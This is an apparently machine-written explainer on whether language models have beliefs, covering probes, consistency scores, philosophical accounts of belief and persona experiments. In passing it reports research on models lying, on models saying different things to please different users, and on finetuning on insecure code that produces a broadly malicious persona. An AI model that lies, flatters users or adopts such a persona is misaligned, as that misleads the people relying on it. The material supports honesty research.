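# Beliefs in language models: whether models can report them, and how they are detected, changed and displayed

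## Language models and the places to look for their beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who use them often say that a model "thinks" or "believes" something, usually to explain an answer it gave or to guess its next one. Whether language models have anything that should be called a belief is an open question, which philosophers and computer scientists approach with quite different tools. Here, "belief" provisionally means whatever state or disposition makes a model treat a claim as true. A claim is a proposition, which can be true or false however it is worded, so "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates" count as the same claim.

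### How a model turns text into probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens. Many tokens are whole words, and others are parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), "picture" is one token, but "picnic" splits into "pic" and "nic". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts; *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes them for philosophers. An attention part brings in information from earlier words, and a small network then processes the result. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in", "Paris" should get most of the probability.

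A program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one chosen at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats the whole calculation for each new token of the answer.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights a little whenever the prediction is off. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), and most of a model's parameters are weights. No weight is an entry for a particular subject, such as vipers. In an older kind of AI, such as the expert system Cyc, programmers stored facts and rules in a knowledge base, and an observer with access and some expertise could look them up. Budding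 uses that contrast to explain why it is hard to find out what a neural network has stored. The weights jointly determine how the network processes an input, and single weights do not generally correspond to single rules.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes inside its layers while it processes a text. They differ from one text to the next, whereas the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The context also varies. It is the text that the model can take into account at a given moment, including the user's question and the conversation so far. If a user tells a chatbot that vipers are a kind of mollusc, the activations change, and so do the probabilities of the words that follow. The weights don't change, and the remark doesn't affect a new conversation unless another program copies it in. So a model may treat a claim as true because of its training or only because of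 the context. Either could be called a belief, so experimenters have to decide which one they want to study.

The first and largest round of training, pre-training, produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. Developers then finetune the model, changing its weights, by training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike. Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the final answer. For the viper example, it might be "Vipers are snakes, and snakes have backbones, so the claim is true." This reasoning is output like any other text, and each step becomes part of the context for the next. It can contain evidence about what a model treats as true, but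 reading it is not the same as reading the activations.

### One claim, four measurements

The viper example comes from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which took it from an existing set of factual claims. "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "A viper has a brain" because every vertebrate has a brain. The second claim does not entail the first, since an octopus has a brain but no backbone. A model could therefore consistently hold that vipers have brains but are not vertebrates.

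The most obvious way to look for a model's belief is to ask a question, such as "Is a viper a vertebrate?", and record whether the model answers yes or no. This takes little effort and works on any model, including those whose owners keep the weights secret. But a single answer is weak evidence of a belief, because the model may be repeating a familiar sentence, playing a character, or going along with the way the user phrased the question.

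Behind the answer lie the probabilities. Take some invented numbers: after "A viper is a vertebrate. True or false?" the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the remainder spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two gives 0.80, which one might read as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It would be a mistake to use the probability of the sentence itself. As the *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explain, the probability of a whole string is a product of next-token probabilities:

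P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". This formula gives nearly every particular sentence a tiny probability, including true ones, and a popular falsehood can easily get a higher probability than an obscure truth. For this reason, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, count a model as believing a claim only if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that number is part of an answer, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will match the 0.80.

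A third place to look is the model's activations. Researchers collect many statements they already know to be true or false, run the model on each, record the activations, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the true statements from the false ones. They can then apply the probe to the viper sentence and compare its output with the model's answer. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design to compare models' answers about whether they are conscious with the outputs of such classifiers.

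The last place to look for a belief is in behavior that depends on the claim, when the model isn't asked about the claim itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty, give the example that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller there when he asks the way from the south of France to the capital. For the viper, one could ask the model to choose animals for a museum display of backbones and see whether it includes any snakes, or one could offer it a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give models bets and practical decisions as well as direct questions about probability. They reason that if a model has a belief, a single quantity should lie behind all its responses.

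These four sources of evidence are not independent. The program picks the answer from the probabilities, and the model computes the probabilities from its activations, so some agreement between them is expected within a single prompt. Agreement between a direct question and a task like the museum display is stronger evidence, since the two prompts share little wording. But conduct depends on aims and instructions as well as beliefs, so a model might leave out the viper because the user asked for animals that don't frighten children.

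### Belief, knowledge, honesty and accuracy

Technical papers often describe models as "knowing" things. Fierro and colleagues trace this usage to tests in which a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and the testers credit it with knowledge if it gives the right word. Knowledge requires more than belief, because one cannot know something false. In their example, Mary can believe that the capital of Germany is Hamburg, but she cannot know it. The traditional account defines knowledge as justified true belief, which leaves unclear whether a model's justification would be a citation, a chain of thought, a trace back to the training documents or something else. Hase and colleagues chose the word "belief" partly to avoid that question, and partly because a model can contain a great deal of knowledge for its readers, as an encyclopedia does, without anyone having shown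 that the model knows anything.

Some definitions drop the requirement that a belief be justified but add stricter conditions in its place. Fierro and colleagues formalise one from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that no belief exists in isolation. On this definition, a model believes a claim if it has high confidence in the claim, also believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies its negation. A model that affirmed "A viper is a vertebrate" and denied "A viper has a brain" would fail. Taken literally, the definition also excludes human beliefs, since nobody believes all the consequences of arithmetic. A milder version, which the same paper draws from J. L. Austin, considers only relevant consequences and requires the connection to hold with high probability instead of always. Any practical test has to be limited in a similar way, if only because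 the experimenters must choose which consequences to ask about.

Honesty and accuracy come apart along a different line. Accuracy is a relation between belief and the world, honesty a relation between statement and belief. Ren and colleagues accordingly define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes with the intent that someone accept it as true. Since a viper is in fact a vertebrate, there are four combinations:

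| The model's belief | The model's statement | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A viper is a vertebrate | "A viper is a vertebrate" | Yes | Yes |
| A viper is a vertebrate | "A viper is not a vertebrate" | Yes | No |
| A viper is not a vertebrate | "A viper is not a vertebrate" | No | Yes |
| A viper is not a vertebrate | "A viper is a vertebrate" | No | No |

In the last row, the model states the opposite of what it believes, but the statement is true, so a test that compared only statements with facts would mark it correct. The same test could not distinguish the second row from the third, because the statement is false in both, though only one of them can be a lie.

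The table omits the case where a model has no belief either way but gives an answer anyway. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when models answer ordinary general-knowledge questions wrongly, they are more often making up an answer in this way than expressing a false belief learned in training. If that is right, we cannot infer a model's beliefs from its errors.

These distinctions matter in practice because developers and outside evaluators want to know whether a system deceives people, and, as Smolin and Wilder point out, the definition of deception presupposes beliefs. An evaluator who finds a false statement cannot tell whether it was a lie or a mistake without some way of establishing what the model believes.

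Correcting a model's belief raises the same problem. If a model denies that vipers are vertebrates and an engineer adjusts its weights until it answers correctly, the belief may have changed, or only the response to that wording. Hase and colleagues therefore check such a correction against several other statements. The model should now also affirm the paraphrase "Vipers are vertebrates" and the entailed claim "A viper has a brain". Its answers to "A viper is venomous" and "Chile is a country" should stay the same, since the first is also about vipers but neither depends on whether they have backbones. If the model still denies that a viper has a brain, the old error remains for anyone who asks a related question.

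### The model's own beliefs and other people's

Language models process a great deal of text about what other people believe, which complicates every measurement. If a user writes "I'm convinced that vipers have no backbone", a good reply has to take account of the user's belief without adopting it. The model should answer that vipers have no backbone if asked what the user thinks, but that they do have one if asked about vipers themselves.

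Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories in which a character's belief can differ from that of an all-knowing reader. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The experimenters label the sentence "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" twice, once from Noor's point of view and once from the reader's. When Noor misses the swap, the sentence is false from her point of view and true from the reader's. The experimenters then train a separate probe on the model's activations for each set of labels.

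They assume that the all-knowing reader's view is the model's own. This assumption is reasonable for a story, but the belief in question is about a fictional pitcher introduced a few sentences earlier. A belief about vipers, which has to come from training, may be different. The example does show that a probe for belief has to rule out the possibility that a classifier is responding to what is true according to the user or a character in the text. Such a classifier could look like a detector of the model's own beliefs as long as everyone involved agrees.

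### How the question arose

In 2021, two groups independently proposed consistency as a condition for belief. In September, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) proposed in *BeliefBank* that a system which believes that eagles are birds should give the same answer however the question is worded, and should also get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. In November, Hase and colleagues proposed much the same two conditions and described *BeliefBank* as concurrent work. Researchers had measured both kinds of consistency before, but had not treated the scores as evidence about belief. Kassner's group left the model unchanged and stored its answers in an external memory, where a second program could revise the ones that clashed. Hase's group instead altered the weights of models with around 100 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards. Their paper appeared at a conference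 in May 2023 as *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023). This version omits the question "Do Language Models Have Beliefs?" from its title and abstract, but keeps the methods and the word "beliefs".

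## Does the concept of belief apply to language models?

Hase's group could have run the same experiments without asking in their title whether language models have beliefs, because a consistency score is the same whatever one calls it. Whether a good score amounts to belief depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the current dispute about these systems to older disagreements about language and cognition.

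### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe a claim is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. In a language model, the belief that vipers are vertebrates would be a pattern in the activations that represents that claim and helps to produce the model's answers. The pattern should also combine with others, such as one representing that vertebrates have brains, to lead the model to conclude that vipers have brains. Representationalists would count it as evidence of the belief if a researcher changed such a pattern and the model's answers and choices about vipers changed to match. If a thorough search found no such pattern, they would deny that the model has the belief, even if it talked fluently about vipers.

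Dispositionalists hold that believing something is a matter of having certain tendencies. On the simplest version, a system believes that vipers are vertebrates if it tends to behave as if they are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also includes tendencies to think and feel. Someone who believes that vipers have backbones will draw conclusions from it and will be surprised to read that they don't. A person can have most of these tendencies and lack the rest, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may then be no plain yes or no to whether she believes it. An experimenter could look for such tendencies in a model by varying the prompt, using direct questions, arguments that rely on the claim, and tasks such as planning a museum display of backbones. A model that affirmed the claim but left every snake out of the display would be an in-between case. Surprise is harder to test. A model can write that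 it is surprised, but a dispositionalist who gives much weight to felt surprise will hesitate to say that it has the belief, even if its behavior is faultless.

Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, start from the fact that people attribute beliefs to explain and predict what others do. Smolin and Wilder quote a recent definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This definition attributes beliefs and desires together, so a single act, such as leaving the viper out of the display, does not settle what a model believes. Interpretationists therefore look for successful predictions in new situations, as in Smolin and Wilder's own experiment, where a single inferred degree of belief predicted capable models' answers to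 many different prompts.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. One can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but a one-sentence description of its switch predicts this just as well. Interpretationists can reply that a system's behavior has to be complex enough for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of it, which is the condition Goldstein and Levinstein give for interpretationism in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* This reply helps with thermostats but helps less with language models, because nobody has a short alternative explanation of their behavior to compare.

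In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the difficulty by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has these if its behavior supports interpreting it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not they are beliefs and desires in the full sense. This is enough for most experiments on language models, but it does not settle whether a model's false statement can be a lie in the same sense as a person's.

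### How high to set the bar

Hase and colleagues set the bar low on purpose. They begin with Dennett, who counted even a thermostat as a believer. Of a raccoon he wrote that one might call its inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure" instead of a belief, but that one would still predict the animal by the ordinary logic of belief. From the philosophers Newen and Starzak they take a definition that asks for somewhat more. A belief is an informational state decoupled from any motivational state, so the raccoon's information that there is food in the bin has to be separable from its urge to eat. Newen and Starzak add several properties:

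- The state can combine with different motivations and with other information.
- It has at least some internal structure.
- The believer is sensitive to new information.
- The believer categorises new beliefs as they develop.
- The believer shows some kind of logical consistency.

The properties associated with belief all come in degrees. Hase and colleagues argue that too strict a standard would exclude many things people earnestly say in everyday life, and that animals and neural networks have these properties to at least some extent.

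Most people contradict themselves on some subject, but this only counts against definitions of belief that require perfect consistency. Someone can have beliefs despite occasional lapses, and it doesn't follow that a system that answers at random has them too. People also do other things that we expect of someone with beliefs. A person who contradicts herself about vipers will usually see the problem when a friend points it out, remember the correction next week, and act on it, while a model with the same consistency score might do none of this.

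If the bar for belief is so low that a thermostat meets it, the finding that a language model also meets it is uninteresting. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions for having representations to some degree, and they base their case for language models on the models meeting them to a higher degree. A claim that a model has beliefs is therefore more informative if it includes the degree. Hase and colleagues, for example, concluded that their small models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

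The philosopher Grace Helton makes sensitivity to new information a much stricter requirement. She argues that believers ought to give up a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, so a state that its holder cannot revise in this way is not a belief. This might seem to mean that a language model believes nothing, since its weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in the context, for instance by accepting a correction or picking up a pattern from a few examples. They distinguish what the weights store from what the activations represent at a given moment, and suggest that the activations could meet Helton's requirement even if the weights do not. These would be odd beliefs, because what a model has learned about vipers would count as a belief only while the model was processing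 a text to which it was relevant.

### Four conditions on an internal state

Representationalists need a way to tell a belief from the many other things that activations might encode. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, and they first explain why they look inside the model at all. With people, one can make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster announces a credence x in some claim, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real credence is p, she expects to receive

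p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The slope of this expression in x is 2(p − x), so she does best by announcing x = p. Researchers can promise a model the same payment, but it cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether money would motivate it if it could. But researchers have an advantage over the forecaster's employer, because they can read and alter every activation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in producing its output. They may have set aside behavioral evidence a little too early, given how well Smolin and Wilder could later predict the decisions of capable models.

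Herrmann and Levinstein's first condition is accuracy. The candidate state should mark mostly true claims as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining and whether there are chairs in the room, but assumes nothing about her views on monetary policy. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet ought reasonably to believe. Accuracy has to be tested on settled facts, and most of these are also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners. A state that encoded either of those properties instead of truth would score very well.

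Coherence means that the state should treat a claim and its negation as opposites, extend to combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when only the wording changes. For example, it should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. An experimenter can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is a weak condition, because a well-constructed fantasy novel also meets it.

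Uniformity requires the same state to track truth on every subject, for cities as well as numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but researchers could not use a method tested on geography to find out what it believed about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein had weak evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that separated true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

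The last condition, use, makes the state more than a record. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a prompt in which someone is about to go out in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella because it will keep the person dry. A researcher then pushes the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern for falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, it was apparently using the state.

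Now suppose that the model still recommends the umbrella, for the same reason as before, and that similar interventions on other claims don't change its answers either. The state might still separate true from false claims almost perfectly, flip with negation and ignore rewording, and do so on every subject. It would then meet the conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity but fail the condition of use. It would be like an accurate thermometer in a house whose heating runs on a timer, where the reading has no effect on the boiler. A researcher could learn a good deal from such a state, even though the model doesn't rely on it.

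Use is also the hardest condition to test. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", which is easy to check. The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because what a believer does depends on its aims, and true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker. If changing the state doesn't change the output, the result is also hard to interpret. The model may have recommended the umbrella because "umbrella" and "rain" occur together in thousands of texts, and still rely on the state in less familiar situations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree and allow that no state in any model may meet them. In that case, they think it would probably not be very useful to say that models have beliefs. Researchers had already found that probes chosen only for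 accuracy or coherence could fail even on negated sentences.

### Whether predicting words requires tracking truth

Many sceptics think the search for beliefs in language models is hopeless because of how developers train the models. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text correctly, whether or not the text is true. If most writers call bats blind, a model that continues "Bats are" with "blind" will predict better than one that continues with the truth. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. These sceptics can point to models that state a falsehood with complete confidence, or that accept a premise in one conversation and its opposite in the next, as one would expect if they only matched patterns.

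Herrmann and Levinstein, who had argued the point at greater length in an earlier paper, say that this wrongly infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, whether or not their beliefs are true. Humans still keep track of the truth, at least on some subjects and some of the time, because it helps them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of predicting the next word in a physics textbook, where some grasp of physics would be useful.

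Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a case in which something like this seems to have happened. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model is unlikely to have relied on memorized games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves played just as well in those games. Learning to predict the next move had apparently led the model to keep track of a board that its training data never described. Other researchers have since suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of separate rules,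 rather than a few general principles, to get from the board to its next move. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that this may make the process look less like thought.

So the argument from training doesn't prove that models cannot track truth, though the reply doesn't show that they do. Othello is also a favourable case, because all the move lists came from real board positions, and knowing the position always helps. Ordinary text includes novels, lies, propaganda and honest mistakes. To predict it well, a model has to track what the writer would say, and the truth is useful only to the extent that it influences the writer. Such training would probably produce some representation of what is true, mixed with representations of what various kinds of people think is true, in proportions that have to be measured by experiment. Finetuning then adds rewards that depend on what human raters like.

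### What sceptics and defenders would put in place of belief

Anyone who denies that models have beliefs needs another explanation of how they write so much that is sensible and new. The most developed alternative treats a model as a kind of library. On this view, a model transmits what people have written without believing it, as a photocopier does, though in a more complicated way. Whatever meaning its text has comes from the text that people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend this view up to a point, then describe a case it fails to explain. A model can make up a new name for a new thing and then use it correctly. No earlier human text contains the name, so its reference can't come from such text. The case would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions.

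A more radical sceptic can deny that the name refers to anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions stand behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions. People still find the text meaningful, and can even acquire true beliefs from it. If the paper is right, we can't read a model's beliefs off its sentences as we do with a human speaker. But the model might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud phonetically. We might well doubt that she means anything by them, but she has plenty of beliefs. The premise that models lack intentions also needs support from a theory of intention, so the argument partly presupposes an answer to the question about minds.

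Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that people who talk with a chatbot are engaged in make-believe. This explains why it is so natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks" something, and why many people who say so would retract the claim if pressed. The account seems to fit casual conversation better than cases where someone relies on the attributed belief to predict what a program will do to their files.

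Among defenders, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, they argue that models answer questions and make suggestions, and that only something with beliefs and desires can do these things. The argument is attractive because it follows ordinary practice. When a stranger gives us directions to the station, we assume they have a view about where it is without first settling on a theory of belief. The argument's weak point is how it describes the evidence. Mallory could say that the chatbot "answers" only as part of the make-believe, and refuting him would require explaining how answering a question differs from producing text that fits it. That explanation would lead back to the theories that the argument was meant to avoid.

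Goldstein and Levinstein take the existing theories one by one and ask whether models meet their conditions. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models act in the way that beliefs and desires require. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, models that plan and carry out programming tasks over many steps with tools such as editors and web browsers. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a test is failing, wants to meet the user's specification, and intends to fix a certain file first. Against this, the user supplies the goal, a new session generally starts with no memory of the last one, and the agent's tendencies come from several rounds of training and instructions that may conflict.

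Goldstein and Levinstein take the problem of instability most seriously. A slight change in the wording of a question can change what a model says, which makes it hard to attribute a settled view to it under any of the three accounts. For an interpretationist, attributing beliefs to the model becomes less useful for predicting its behavior. A dispositionalist finds no steady disposition, and a representationalist has to doubt whether a state that guides behavior under one prompt but not another can be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible explanations. The model may have stable beliefs but say different things to please different users, in which case the instability is evidence of insincerity. Alternatively, each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one that writes poetry and the one that plays chess share only the network that runs them.

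### Who the believer would be

The suggestion that there may be one agent per conversation raises the question of which entity would hold the beliefs, which rarely comes up for humans or animals such as raccoons. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates that philosophers have proposed and add two more, both based on personas. A persona is a stable character with recognisable values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be.

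| Candidate | What it would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The architecture and weights, the same in every conversation | Its behavior varies wildly from one conversation to another |
| Hardware | Particular chips running the model | One conversation can pass through several data centres, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model at work in one conversation, on whatever hardware | It can change character halfway through |
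| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the company swaps one model for another | The new model has to rebuild all internal states from the transcript |
| Persona in one conversation | The part of a conversation in which the model keeps one character | A new persona begins with access to the old one's memories |
| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce a given character | Its conversations share no memories and can involve contradictory beliefs |

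Chalmers prefers the thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that none of these candidates is a unified entity, because the steps of a conversation are connected only by the transcript and by the similar weights that process it. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction after 100 tokens draws on the stored results of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers for every token, which makes 64,000 separate connections.

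The number shows only that a lot of information moves, but Beckmann and Butlin also give an example of what that information is. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before it had written the first word of that line. Attention then carried the plan forward. If the company switched models after "His hunger", the new model would receive those two words but not the plan, and might well end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another, which favours the virtual instance over the thread.

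Personas make it harder to say whether a model has beliefs. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described language models as role-playing, able to take the part of almost any character the text calls for. If role-play is all they do, a statement about vipers belongs to a character, as Hamlet's statements belong to Hamlet, and the network behind it does not believe it. Beckmann and Butlin think this account underrates how stable some of the characters are. A model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious on unrelated subjects, and different sets of bad examples seem to lead to much the same malicious character.

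They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation that had led the model to present itself as a conscious being. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations from its earlier turns towards the assistant character, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment involved one model and one conversation, and they call the results preliminary. The results suggest that the model's current character depends partly on its own past activations, and not only on the text of the conversation.

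Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a pattern that distinguishes true from false claims can depend on the persona the model has adopted. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that a model's representations of truth stay largely intact when it convincingly plays a historical figure. For example, a model can apparently speak as Charles Darwin without taking on his view of heredity. Finetuning that produces a malicious character changes these representations more broadly. If these results hold up, a deep change of persona is more like a change of belief than ordinary role-play is, which is closer to acting.

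Beckmann and Butlin are left with three candidates: the virtual instance and the two kinds of persona. The best objection to counting personas as separate minds is based on the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and most people would say he was still the same person. A model that changes persona in mid-conversation likewise keeps access to everything before the change. A different objection applies to a persona that spans conversations. If two users tell it incompatible things about last week's news, it will believe both a claim and its negation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many branches might differ between branches as a person differs from one year to the next.

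The answer may differ from one belief to another. A belief from training, such as that vipers are vertebrates, should show up in every conversation and under most personas, while the belief that the user's snake is called Doris exists in only one conversation. An experimenter can tell these kinds of belief apart by changing the conversation, then the persona, then the model, one at a time. Smolin and Wilder began to do this by comparing copies of the same model that had reasoned separately about the same case. The copies tended to hold similar beliefs, but each copy's own answers usually predicted its decisions better than another copy's answers did.

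## Asking the same thing in different forms: tests of logical consistency

Goldstein and Levinstein worried that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. Experimenters can easily measure the size of this problem by asking about one claim in several forms, or about claims that follow from one another, and counting how often the answers are consistent.

### Three consistency scores

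One of the three scores Hase and colleagues used is paraphrase consistency. To calculate it, they paired different wordings of the same question and measured the share of pairs in which a model gave the same answer to both. Suppose an experimenter asks in four different wordings whether vipers are vertebrates, and a model answers yes to three and no to the fourth. Four wordings make six pairs, and only the three pairs among the yes answers agree, so the model scores 50%. A model that wrongly answered no all four times would score 100%, because the score doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

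The claim "A viper is a vertebrate" entails "A viper has a brain". For pairs like this, entailment accuracy is the share of cases where a model gets the second claim right, out of those where it got the first right. If the model denies that vipers are vertebrates, the pair is not counted, because that denial implies nothing about whether vipers have brains.

Contrapositive accuracy tests the same implication in its contrapositive form. "If a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain" is logically equivalent to "If a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate". Of the cases where the model denies the conclusion (that a viper has a brain), the score is the share where it also denies the premise (that a viper is a vertebrate). A model that denies both is wrong about vipers twice, but its answers are consistent with the implication.

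| "A viper is a vertebrate" | "A viper has a brain" | Entailment accuracy | Contrapositive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms | Affirms | Pass | Not counted |
| Affirms | Denies | Fail | Fail |
| Denies | Affirms | Not counted | Not counted |
| Denies | Denies | Not counted | Pass |

### The results from 2021

Hase's group finetuned two small models on different datasets, with five copies for each dataset. BART-base, with 139 million parameters, wrote short answers to factual questions. Its paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on zsRE, which has questions such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?", and 25.8% on a second set the group built from the database Wikidata5m. The prompts in the second set are stilted ("Mary Good has relation 'award received' to"), and the paraphrases use another form of the name and a synonym for the relation.

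BART-base answered 21% of the zsRE questions and 10% of the Wikidata questions correctly. On zsRE, its consistency was 91.8% when its first answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong. This gap would be expected if the model could retrieve the facts it had learned under most wordings of a question, and guessed the other answers in a way that depended on the wording. On the Wikidata questions, consistency was only 37.2% even when the first answer was right. This may be partly because the score counts different answers as inconsistent even when both are correct. Mary Good, for example, won several awards, so a model that names a different one in reply to each wording has not contradicted itself.

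The viper claims come from a third dataset, LeapOfThought, on which the group tested RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that labels claims true or false. Its entailment accuracy was 85.6% and its contrapositive accuracy was 16.5%. The gap seems odd at first because the two forms of the implication are equivalent, so any pair of answers that violates one also violates the other.

One explanation is that the model had learned which words go together. Text about vipers is full of animal vocabulary, so a model could affirm that vipers are vertebrates and that they have brains without connecting the two claims. Its entailment accuracy would look good because both claims are true. The missing connection would show only when the model made a mistake, such as denying that vipers have brains. A model that inferred "has a brain" from "is a vertebrate" would then have to deny that vipers are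 vertebrates, whereas one that relied on association would still affirm it. RoBERTa-base made the same kind of error in more than four-fifths of cases.

Hase and colleagues qualify this reading in an appendix. Every starting fact in the dataset is true, and the model was too inclined to answer "true". Out of every 1,000 facts, it affirmed about 937 (93.7%) and denied 63. The published scores imply that it got the entailed claim wrong about 135 times after affirming the fact and 27 times after denying it. The same 135 failures lower both scores. They are a small share of the 937 affirmed facts, which leaves an accuracy of 85.6%, but most of the 162 wrong answers about entailed claims, which leaves a contrapositive score of about 16.5%. If the two answers had been unrelated, the contrapositive score would have been about 6%, so there was some connection between them, although it might only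 mean that the model knew more about some animals than about others.

Better evidence for association is that the model labelled 83.7% of the entailed claims correctly overall, and only about two points more, 85.6%, when it had affirmed the underlying fact. Most of the high entailment score therefore reflects ordinary accuracy about the entailed claims and is weak evidence of inference.

### BeliefBank

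Kassner and colleagues studied how to repair contradictions as well as count them. They quote a question-answering model that answered that oxygen is colorless, but answered "blue" when asked its color. It also answered that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. Their system, BeliefBank, corrects the model's answers afterwards without changing the model.

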